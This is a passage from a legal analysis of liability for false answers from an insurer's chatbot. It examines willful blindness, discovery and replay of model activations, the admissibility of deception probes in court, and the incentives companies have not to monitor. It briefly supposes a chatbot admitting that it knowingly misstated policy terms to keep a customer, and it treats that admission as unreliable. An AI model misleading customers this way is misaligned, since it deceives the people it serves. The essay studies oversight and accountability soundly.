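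Companies will also cite *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case from March 2026. Cox, an internet provider, received at least 163,148 infringement notices in two years but cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded Sony and other plaintiffs $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict, holding that knowing about infringement and continuing to provide service was not enough to make Cox liable (Crouch, 2026, *Knowledge Isn’t Enough*). As Mondaq quotes the opinion, Cox was not liable for providing a service knowing that "it will be used by some to infringe copyrights."

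*Cox* gives the insurer little help, because Cox was sued over what its subscribers did, while the insurer has to answer for its own chatbot's statement. The developer in version 2 could make better use of the case if the customer claimed that the developer had helped the insurer mislead people.

The two sides are mostly disagreeing about which category to use. In version 1, if the customer's answer was flagged, it belongs to all four of these:

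| Category | Share of answers that are false |
|---|---|
| All answers | 1% |
| Flagged answers | 23% |
| Answers about empty houses | About 50% |
| Flagged answers about empty houses | 97% |

Probability theory doesn't determine which category a court should use. *SuperValu* suggests using the narrowest category that a responsible person at the company had actually recognized, because that comes closest to what the person believed. This approach protects an ordinary publisher, which knows only that a small share of what it prints is wrong, but not an editor who keeps printing a column knowing that its writer invents nearly all his quotations.

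The case is harder when a manager knows that about half the answers on empty houses are wrong and then stops looking. The Supreme Court gave no number for "high probability", but it described the willfully blind defendant as someone who "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts." An even chance of error doesn't seem to fit that description, so the customer would do better to argue that the manager implied too much confidence. A 97 percent chance of error does fit, but only if the manager knew that this answer, or others just like it, had been flagged.

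This approach has a gap, because a company can avoid recognizing a narrow category by never sorting its answers by subject. The customer could call that avoidance too, but it counts only if the company already believed the relevant fact was highly probable. It isn't enough for managers to suspect that an audit would find something wrong, because every chatbot gives some false answers. A company that looked a little and stopped is therefore at greater risk under the doctrine than one that never looked, which may give companies a reason not to look. Negligence law treats the two companies more equally because it also covers what a company should have found out.

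### Innocent reasons for not measuring

Pentalpha had no plausible innocent reason for misleading its own lawyer. When a court asked Sham whether the lawyer would have done better had he known about SEB's fryer, Sham could say only that a patent search is not an "easy job". An insurer that doesn't use a probe can usually offer several reasons, so a court can't as easily infer that it was avoiding knowledge.

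Cost is the most obvious reason not to look. A very accurate chatbot may not need a probe. With a less accurate one, the probe can be worth its cost, but the insurer would pay for it and the customers would get the benefit. An insurer that refuses for this reason is selfish and probably negligent, but it isn't necessarily trying to avoid learning anything.

Privacy can also be a serious reason not to look. A log of flagged questions about empty houses could help burglars, because it lists which houses will be empty and when. Poor accuracy is a good reason if the insurer's own tests revealed it. Latency, the delay before an answer appears, is a weaker reason because a simple probe adds very little, though waiting for an employee to review flagged answers would take much longer.

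A court could test these reasons by asking whether the company used a cheaper or safer check that avoided the problem. An insurer worried about privacy could run the probe on questions its staff wrote. One worried about delay could score the day's conversations overnight, and one that found the probe inaccurate could compare 50 answers a month with the policy by hand. If the managers also rejected all of these alternatives, their stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

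The timing and scope of the decision also matter. An insurer that turns off every probe during a budget cut looks less suspicious than one that turns off scoring only for questions about empty houses, two days after a customer complains about them. An insurer also looks less suspicious if it tells its developer and its regulator about the decision. In *SuperValu*, the plaintiffs had evidence that the chains tried to keep regulators from finding out about the discounts. Just Security describes similar evidence against Backpage, a website whose executives were charged with facilitating prostitution. For example, Backpage had capped the number of alerts it sent to a national center for missing and exploited children.

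A company will often have mixed motives. The memo that ends the probe may mention its cost in the first paragraph and the risk of lawsuits in the second. The Supreme Court didn't have to address this in *Global-Tech*, because it found only one motive. Kennedy suggested in his dissent that the blame for staying blind may depend on a person's reasons. A court could ask whether the managers would have made the same decision if the scores could never be used in a lawsuit. The insurer in version 3 could respond fairly convincingly if it had kept checking answers about empty houses by hand after switching off the probe.

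## Obtaining internal evidence and using it in court

When the customer sues, they probably have only a screenshot of the conversation. The insurer or the developer holds the scores, the managers' emails and the model. In an American lawsuit, the customer can demand these in discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The customer then has to persuade a judge to let the jury hear the evidence.

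A $40,000 claim under state law would normally go to a state court, since federal courts generally hear such claims only if the parties are from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. But most states have rules close to the federal ones, and the main rulings on evidence from AI companies come from federal courts.

### What the companies already have

In version 1 the insurer has a log of scores, but other records may be more useful. If an engineer wrote to a manager that the chatbot had again been wrong about empty houses, the message would show what a person believed, which a score can't. If the chatbot looks up passages of the policy before it answers, the insurer may also have a record of the passages retrieved. A record showing that the 30-day clause reached the model would establish that the chatbot had the right information, without an expert having to explain an activation.

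The relevant records depend on the legal claim and on how the system works. *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, compares two copyright disputes. News publishers say OpenAI copied their articles into its training data. Britannica says Perplexity, an AI search company, copies its content from the web to answer users' questions, so Perplexity's training data is not in dispute. Similarly, a customer who alleges fraud needs evidence of what managers believed, while one who alleges negligence needs error rates and the cost of checking.

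Some evidence is already public, such as the system card in which Anthropic describes "fabrication awareness", and new state laws will produce more documents of this kind. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, survey these laws in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and a transparency report, which can be a system card. They must also send regulators confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

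Pao and colleagues expect plaintiffs to compare these records with what companies tell the public. Their main example is Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it was required to tell regulators what had actually happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Michigan let key claims proceed. The court found the gaps between the regulatory record and the public statements large enough to support allegations of falsity and scienter.

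A developer could face the same comparison if its system card reported frequent fabrication while its advertisements promised accurate answers. The reports to regulators would help the insurance customer less, because they concern catastrophes rather than matters like burst pipes. Connecticut's new law also requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal reports of catastrophic risk. Specifying who receives warnings would be valuable in ordinary cases too, because plaintiffs often struggle to show that a warning reached a responsible person.

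### Recreating the activations

Companies rarely store activations, partly because doing so takes so much space. Llama-3.3-70B, the open model that Obeso and colleagues tested, has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations take about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for an exchange of 1,000 tokens. The text of the same exchange takes about four kilobytes.

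Anyone who has the text and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can usually compute the activations again. To write an answer, a model calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chance affects only the picking. In a replay, the expert feeds in the recorded tokens instead of letting the model pick new ones, so chance no longer plays a part:

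h(t) = F(x₁, x₂, …, x_t; W)

Here *h(t)* is the list of activations at token *t* in one layer, and x₁ to x_t are all the tokens up to that point, including the system prompt and the customer's question. *W* stands for the weights, and *F* is the fixed series of calculations the model performs. In the standard design, later tokens don't affect *h(t)*, so the expert can run the whole conversation through the model at once and get the activations the model had when it produced each word of the answer.

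An expert who reruns the model on the same input gets activations close to the originals but not always identical, because computers round numbers and different chips may add them in a different order. This rarely changes a probe's score much. For example, a probe with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1 gives a score of 0.818 for original activations of (2, −1). If rounding changes the activations to (2.01, −1.02), the score is still 0.818 to three decimal places. But if the expert leaves out the system prompt, the activations might be quite different, perhaps (1, −1.2), which would give a score of 0.475.

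Several things can spoil a replay:

- The weights may be gone. Developers retire old models, and an insurer that rents a model never has a copy. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but not every developer has made such a promise.
- Part of the input may be missing, such as the system prompt, the retrieved policy passages, earlier messages or reasoning that the customer never saw.
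- The model may have changed. A developer can update it without changing its name, or a deployer can switch to a compressed copy.
- Some large models send each token through only part of the network, and on some servers the choice of part depends on which other requests arrive at the same moment. Nobody can recreate those requests.

An expert can test the setup before relying on it. In version 1, they can replay old conversations and compare the results with the logged scores. Version 4 has no logged scores, but the expert can calculate how likely the replayed model is to give the recorded answer. A probability of 60 percent for "Yes, you're covered" makes the setup plausible, while one in a million means that something is missing or the model has changed. A high probability isn't conclusive, because a slightly different system prompt might make the same answer just as likely.

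Asking the chatbot the same question again produces a new answer with new activations. This helps show what the chatbot tends to say, but it can't recover what happened inside the chatbot when it gave the original answer.

### What a court will order a company to hand over

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 allows discovery of anything that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers the amount at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The customer can point out that only the companies have the evidence, and the insurer can reply that the claim is for just $40,000.

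The litigation between OpenAI and the New York Times shows how much data a court may order an AI company to hand over. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for all 20 million. He thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing confidentiality order gave users enough privacy.

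In March 2026 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to block copied articles and books. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered the company to hand over parts of its president's journal. A fraud plaintiff might learn more from a journal than from all the logs, because a journal records what a person thought.

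The insurance customer needs far less than this. Their own conversation and the 400 others about empty houses would be enough to look for a pattern, so an objection based on scale would be weak.

A secrecy objection would be stronger, because activations and weights reveal how the product works, while chat logs contain text the company has already sent to users. The nearest ruling is *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al.* (2026), from the federal trial court in Fort Worth, Texas. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI for making ChatGPT the only chatbot integrated into the iPhone. They wanted OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have integrated xAI's chatbot too. Judge Hal Ray found the code irrelevant to that claim. He added that even if it were relevant, plaintiffs seeking material this sensitive must first show that they tried to get the information in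 other ways.

The insurance customer has a better argument for relevance, because nobody in the Texas case claimed that ChatGPT had malfunctioned. Ray's other point still applies. The customer should first request logs and test reports, and ask the chatbot the question about empty houses a few hundred times. In a negligence case, that evidence may be enough.

The insurer might also object that the customer can't show that an internal signal ever existed. The writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* wanted the datasets Meta had used to refine its Llama models, but they similarly couldn't know whether their books were in them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that plaintiffs don't have to prove their case to get discovery, and ordered Meta to produce the datasets. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes how the court refused to order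 the raw data behind them because of its size. By the same reasoning, the customer could ask for the activations behind one answer but not for those behind every answer the chatbot has given.

No court appears to have ordered a company to produce activations or probe scores, or to permit a replay.

### Can the customer's expert run the replay?

Rule 34 allows a party to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents, electronic data and objects the other side controls. A company generally doesn't have to create new documents for its opponent, so the insurer could argue that it needn't produce the activations because they don't exist until somebody computes them. The customer would rely on the word "test". An expert who tests the brakes of a crashed car also produces measurements that didn't exist before, and testing a model, unlike testing brakes, doesn't wear it out.

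The official note to the 2006 amendment, which extended testing to electronic data, supports the insurer's position. According to the note, the change doesn't create a routine right of direct access to a company's computer systems. A developer would add that anyone who copies the weights has the whole product.

A court could meet both concerns by having the replay run on the developer's machines, with the customer's expert present and only the scores leaving the building. Rule 26(c) lets judges protect trade secrets with orders like this, and courts already use them for source code. Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025) discusses similar inspection protocols for training data. It cites *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which access to the defendant's training data led to a finding of infringement without a trial.

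The inspection's usefulness would depend on its terms. If the developer chose the probe, it could choose one that rarely flags anything. The expert should be able to bring their own probe and run comparison questions with known answers.

The computing needed to replay one conversation costs a few cents, but the developer's engineers have to rebuild the old setup. If that takes 40 hours at $200 an hour, it costs $8,000, a fifth of the customer's $40,000 claim, and the experts on both sides will probably charge more. If 50 customers with the same loss sued together, the $8,000 would be 0.4 percent of the $2 million at stake. Replays are much more likely in group lawsuits and large defamation cases than in a dispute over one burst pipe.

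In version 2, the customer may have sued only the insurer. The customer can still subpoena the developer under Rule 45, which also covers testing, but the court must protect nonparties from significant expense. Getting the developer's scores would be easier if the insurer's contract entitled it to them, because many courts treat records that a party has a legal right to obtain as under its control. The customer could then demand the scores from the insurer.

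### Keeping the evidence from disappearing

A company has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. For the insurer, that is probably when the customer disputes its refusal to pay. By then, routine deletion may already have removed the conversation.

Courts can order a company to stop routine deletion. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes a May 2025 order that made OpenAI keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The court refused to narrow the order days later, then ended the continuing obligation that autumn.

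A judge could in theory order a company to store activations as well. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the operators of TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to save data that their server otherwise held only temporarily in memory. But for a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, the activations for 20 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would fill about 26,000 terabytes. The company can preserve nearly the same information by keeping the text, the system prompts, the retrieved passages and one copy of the weights (about 140 gigabytes). The customer's lawyer should ask for those items, along with the probe, its threshold and any scores.

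Rule 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies if a party should have kept the information but didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it. A judge can order whatever is necessary to undo the harm to the other side. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavorable, or end the case, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

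If the insurer deletes the score log after the customer complains, a replay can replace only part of the lost evidence. The insurer can argue that a replay regenerates the scores, such as a 0.93, but the replay can't show that a manager opened the log on a Tuesday in March, which matters more for fraud. Rule 37(e) doesn't help the customer in version 3, because an insurer that switches off a probe before anyone threatens to sue hasn't lost any evidence.

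The OpenAI plaintiffs asked for sanctions in July 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their claim that OpenAI deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs. According to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), they also say an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted what the company had told them earlier. These are allegations, but similar disputes could easily arise over probes. A developer that tells a court it can't search its records for signs of fabrication will be in trouble if its safety team has been doing so.

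### Lawyers' tests and internal reviews

After the customer complains, the insurer's lawyers may hire an expert to run a replay in private. The work-product rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. The customer can get it only by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to obtain the equivalent. If the customer has access to the model and can run their own replay, a court would probably protect the insurer's. If the insurer has the only surviving copy of the system prompt, the customer has a much better claim to it, because a document written before the dispute isn't work product.

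A company can't protect routine monitoring from disclosure by sending the results to its lawyers. Capital One tried to protect a report on its 2019 data breach by having its law firm commission it. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to produce the report because the bank would have needed much the same one even without a lawsuit. An insurer that scores every answer each night would have an even weaker claim to protection.

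Attorney-client privilege would normally cover a memo in which a lawyer advises the insurer to switch off the probe. The insurer could lose the privilege if it used the advice to further a fraud or relied on the advice in its defense. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so even if the memo stays secret, managers would have to answer questions about when they switched off the probe and which flags they had seen.

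Companies have also asked courts for a "self-critical analysis" privilege, so that they can examine their own failings without creating evidence for plaintiffs. A few courts have recognized one since the 1970s, mostly for hospitals' reviews of patient care. But in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine safety reviews done before an accident, reasoning that companies have good reasons to do them anyway, including to avoid lawsuits. Some states have passed laws that protect insurers' internal reviews. Illinois, for example, protects certain voluntary audits of compliance with insurance law. A monthly audit of the chatbot's answers might qualify there, but an automatic log of scores probably wouldn't.

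### Would a judge admit the replay?

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Judges often assess a method's reliability using the considerations listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993).

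| Consideration | A falsity probe on the insurance chatbot |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, but the expert also needs results for insurance questions |
| Have other scientists reviewed it? | Partly, as much of the research is very recent |
| What is the error rate? | Known only for the model, subjects and threshold in each test |
| Are there standards for using it? | None in general use, so two experts may build different probes |
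| Do specialists accept it? | Widely for finding patterns, but not as proof of what a model knew |

A probe's error rate is the most likely reason for a judge to exclude it. Error rates measured on Wikipedia passages or role-played deception may not hold for questions about exclusions in a home insurance policy. A careful expert would test the probe on the exact model and system prompt from the dispute, using several hundred insurance questions with known answers, and report how many false answers it caught and how many true ones it flagged. They would also set the threshold for flagging an answer before replaying the disputed conversation.

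Courts have already dealt with a comparable technology. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a psychologist charged with health-care fraud offered a brain scan as evidence that he was telling the truth. The Sixth Circuit upheld its exclusion, partly because nobody knew the test's error rate outside the laboratory. The testing company had also scanned him again after one session indicated deception. An expert who tries several probes on a model and reports only the one that flagged the answer is selecting results in much the same way.

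An expert can still draw an unreliable opinion from a reliable probe. Measuring that a chatbot's activations resemble those that accompany false answers doesn't establish that the chatbot knew its answer was false. The Supreme Court has said that judges may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too wide. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which the rate at which researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations differed by 53 percentage points from the rate reflected in its output. An expert who finds the 30-day limit in the activations therefore hasn't shown that the model used it. Konrad and colleagues argue that decisions about whether to approve AI systems for use should consider internal evidence alongside tests of behavior and independent review, and that seems right for trials too.

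For negligence, the expert can give the more modest opinion that a probe the insurer could have bought would have flagged this answer. A judge could reasonably admit the replay for this purpose even after excluding it as proof of knowledge.

Judges can also exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Jurors may treat a feature labeled "deception" as proof that the model was deceptive, though the label is a researcher's interpretation. A judge could require the expert to refer to the feature by a number instead. The sentences that Anthropic's activation verbalizer produces are riskier, because they read like the model's private thoughts and Anthropic warns that they can be fabricated.

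### Logs as warnings

In version 1, the customer may not need to satisfy Rule 702 for the log itself. The policy already proves that the answer was false, so the customer would use the log to show that the insurer had a warning. For that purpose, what managers thought of the probe matters more than how accurate it was. Someone will still have to explain to the jury what a score of 0.93 meant, but an employee who worked with the scores could describe how the insurer used them.

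The log is relevant to a manager's state of mind only if the manager saw it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, uses nearly the same example to explain Rule 104(b). Currently the customer must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the manager had read the log. In May 2026 the committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on a simpler test. The customer would only have to show that a jury could find that the evidence makes an important fact more or less probable. A record of the manager opening the file should satisfy either test. Without one, the customer could still use the log to argue that a careful insurer would have read it.

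### Hearsay and the chatbot's account of itself

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts usually exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. The federal rules define a statement as something a person says or does, so a score or a chatbot's answer normally isn't hearsay. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which isn't possible with an AI process. Engineers' messages are statements by people, but the customer can generally use them against the engineers' employer if they are about the engineers' work.

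A statement can be false even if the hearsay rule doesn't exclude it. Suppose the customer opens a new chat and the chatbot writes, "I knew the limit was 30 days, but I wanted to keep you as a customer." A court could admit this as an example of what the chatbot produces, but it shouldn't admit it as an explanation of the earlier answer, because the chatbot can't access that answer's activations from the new chat. Starbuck would likewise need an expert at trial to show that Gemini's "admission" was accurate.

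The customer also has to authenticate machine output, such as a score from the insurer's own probe, by showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets them do this by describing the system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay from the Texas Law Review, examines the complaint that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. The committee treats authenticity as a lower standard than reliability, and proving that the score of 0.93 is genuine doesn't establish that the probe works.

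### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but less clearly when a technician who knows nothing about a probe prints out its scores. The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

The committee rewrote the proposal in 2026 after mixed public comments. Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether opponents and independent evaluators have access to the system. A replay does well on reproducibility if the weights and inputs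 survive, but badly on access if only the developer can run the model.

The note also says that judges should usually find a process unreliable if nobody can explain how it works, though an expert can overcome this by showing how the machine was trained and that it makes few errors. It is easy to explain a simple probe's arithmetic, but hard to explain why the particular activations it uses should track falsity. The argument for a probe's reliability would therefore have to rest mainly on its validation results.

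The proposal has stalled. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and the body above it agreed in June (Proskauer, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed at all, and Lawyers for Civil Justice proposed an agenda in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

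The delay makes little difference to the insurance customer, who would need an expert to explain a replay anyway. It may not yet matter much to other litigants either. A witness in US Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law in January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert.

### Safety measures added afterwards

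If the insurer installs a probe a month after the pipe bursts, Rule 407 prevents the customer from using that decision to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. Otherwise, companies might hesitate to fix a problem for fear of seeming to admit it.

The rule has limits. If the insurer argues that a probe would have been impractical, the customer can use the later installation to show that one was feasible. Many courts also apply the rule only to the improvement itself, not to the investigation that led to it. A court could therefore admit a report that found the chatbot wrong about empty houses, even if it excludes the decision to install a probe.

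The parties could also dispute timing. If the insurer had installed the probe after the false answer but before the pipe burst, the customer would argue that Rule 407 doesn't apply because the harm had not yet happened. Rule 407 also gives no protection to a probe installed after one customer's loss in a suit by another customer whose pipe bursts later.

### Disclosure in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes internal evidence easier for some victims to obtain. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault.

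Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. Under the directive's preamble, evidence can include new documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying material it already has. That would cover a summary of logged scores, but it is less clear whether it covers a replay, which computes something new.

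If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut this presumption. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to hide anything, whereas an American plaintiff must do so to get a comparable presumption under Rule 37(e). Under Article 10, the court will also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure.

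The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, so these rules could help a user who eats a poisonous mushroom because a chatbot called it edible. They won't help most of the plaintiffs discussed so far, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as Moffatt's airfare, or purely reputational loss, such as Starbuck's.

The insurance customer is a borderline case. The unpaid claim is a financial loss, but the flooded house is damaged property, and the customer might say they would have turned off the water if the chatbot had answered correctly. They would still have to show that a wrong answer about a policy makes the chatbot unsafe, since the directive defines a defect as a lack of the safety people are entitled to expect. The preamble also says that information isn't a product. Under the old directive, the EU's highest court held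 in 2021 that a health column's wrong advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's answer differs because defective software may have produced it, but no court has yet applied the new directive to one.

In EU countries, claimants alleging fraud, defamation or careless advice have to rely on national rules of procedure, which often give them much less evidence than American discovery would. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems in fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

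## What each rule would lead developers to do

A company that measures its chatbot's internal signals may find that some of the chatbot's answers are false. If the company is liable only for falsehoods it knows about, it may prefer not to measure, since measuring could make it liable. Its customers would then keep receiving false answers that measuring would have caught. This could be reason enough to exclude internal signals from the legal test for fault, even if they are real and reliable.

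How serious the problem is depends on the liability rule, and on what else the company gains or loses by measuring.

### The insurer's calculation

In the negligence example, 40 false answers a year cost customers $5,000 each, or $200,000 in all. A probe and staff to check its flags cost $61,280 and prevent $120,000 of that loss. The table shows what the insurer would pay in a year if every customer with a good claim recovered the full amount.

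| Rule | No probe | Probe, flags checked | Probe, flags ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known falsehoods | $0 | $61,280 | $140,000 |
| Negligence | $120,000 to $200,000 | $61,280 | $140,000 |
| Liability without fault | $200,000 | $141,280 | $220,000 |

If developers are liable only for statements they know are false, an insurer without a probe pays nothing, because nobody there knows that any particular answer is false. An insurer that runs the probe and checks the flags spends $61,280 without reducing its damages. One that runs the probe for $20,000 and ignores the flags could owe another $120,000 if a manager read them and a court treats that as knowledge. The insurer therefore does best without a probe, which saves it $61,280 but costs its customers an extra $120,000. The willful blindness doctrine changes little, because it applies to those who avoid confirming a strong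 suspicion, and an insurer that has never measured anything has no such suspicion.

Liability without fault reverses the result. The insurer pays for every harmful error, so the probe saves it $58,720. The insurer and its customers together save the same amount, so the insurer has the right incentive without a judge having to calculate anything.

Under negligence, an insurer that checks the flags has taken reasonable care and doesn't pay for the errors the probe misses. An insurer without a probe owes damages to at least the 24 customers whose answers the probe would have flagged. It may owe all 40, because each can argue that a probe with a 60 percent catch rate would more likely than not have caught their answer. Using the probe saves the insurer between $58,720 and $138,720, but only if courts would find it careless not to use one. To prove that carelessness, a customer needs evidence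 of how often the chatbot is wrong.

### What could change the result

The table assumes that everyone with a good claim recovers, which is unrealistic. Moffatt went to a tribunal over a $650 airfare, but few people would. Under liability without fault, the probe saves the insurer money only if more than about 51 percent of the harmed customers recover their losses. If fewer do, paying their claims costs the insurer less than using the probe.

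Delay has a similar effect. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that Meta now faces a $25 billion penalty over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, many details of which came out nearly ten years ago. Meta expects to win its appeal, and legal experts think a court will at least reduce the amount. If the insurer could put off paying $120,000 for ten years and earn 8 percent a year on its money, the debt would be worth about $55,600 today, which is less than the probe costs. A dispute over a burst pipe should end much sooner, but a developer releasing a new kind of product may reasonably expect the longer delay.

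Reputation, by contrast, can give the insurer a reason to buy the probe. The probe prevents 24 harmful errors a year at a cost of about $2,550 each. If an error costs the insurer more than that in canceled policies, complaints and bad press, the insurer should buy the probe even if it could never lose a lawsuit. Losing one family that insures its house and two cars might cost that much. A developer can have the same motive if its business customers ask for error rates before they sign.

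### Prodigy

American courts created a similar incentive for early internet services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York ruled for CompuServe in a libel suit over a newsletter the company carried without reviewing. The court treated CompuServe like a bookstore, liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel.

Prodigy, a competitor, promoted itself as a family service. It filtered out offensive words and had people enforce its guidelines. When an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused a brokerage firm of fraud, the firm sued. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court decided that this control over content made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for what its users posted whether or not it knew about it. For other services, moderating now carried more legal risk than doing nothing.

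Congress reversed the decision less than nine months later by passing Section 230, which also protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. Lawmakers evidently took the incentive seriously, but they acted so quickly that the case is little evidence of how services would have behaved. The comparison with a probe is also inexact, because Prodigy lost for exercising control, not because its screening had revealed anything about the post. Since no user wrote the chatbot's words, the insurer can't avoid responsibility for them by controlling them less and can only avoid learning that they are false.

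### Patents that engineers don't read

Patent law is a better test because companies have faced the incentive for much longer. A company that infringes a patent is liable even if it didn't know the patent existed. But a court can award up to three times the ordinary damages if the infringement was willful, which usually requires proof that the company knew of the patent. Karshtedt argues in *Enhancing Patent Damages* that this treats companies that search for patents in good faith worse than those that don't search at all.

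In a 2003 article, the law professor Mark Lemley and the lawyer Ragesh Tangri described how companies reason under this rule: "from the perspective of a potential infringer, ignorance is bliss" (as quoted by Stanford Law School). Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, later surveyed scientific researchers and found that 37 percent of those in electronics and software had been told not to read patents. A separate survey of corporate legal staff found that companies often don't search for patents before they start developing a product.

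These surveys show that lawyers' advice changed, at least in some industries, but it is less clear how much the advice reduced patent reading. Across all fields, few researchers said that fear of greater liability kept them from reading patents, and concern about willful infringement was lower in biotechnology and chemistry.

The patent example also shows that liability without fault doesn't solve the problem if knowledge increases the damages. Suppose the insurer pays for every harmful error, and pays triple, or $15,000, for each one that its probe flagged but staff failed to correct in time. If staff miss 4 of the 24 harmful errors it flagged, the insurer pays $201,280 in all, slightly more than the $200,000 it would pay without a probe. A cautious insurer might therefore decide not to use one.

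Courts have begun to question whether refusing to look protects a company. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Willful Blindness* describes *Motiva v. HTC* (2019), in which the plaintiff alleged that HTC, an electronics company, told its employees not to review other companies' patents. A federal judge in Texas, who had to accept the allegations as true at that stage, held that this was enough to let a claim of willful infringement proceed. In another case that year, a court found no willful blindness and ruled for the defendant on willfulness before trial. A policy of not reading patents may therefore still protect a company with a decent explanation for it.

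### Meta's research after 2021

Meta is the closest comparison to a company that switches off its probe. It hired social scientists to study how its services affected people, and in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal findings about harm to teenagers' mental health. Several researchers have since described what changed.

*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) gives the most detailed account. Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a US Senate subcommittee that after Haugen's disclosures, researchers in sensitive areas had to get a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage. He said Meta also had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them. In one of his virtual reality studies, 44 percent of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness but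 sometimes sexual advances. Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm from his research because, he said, it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

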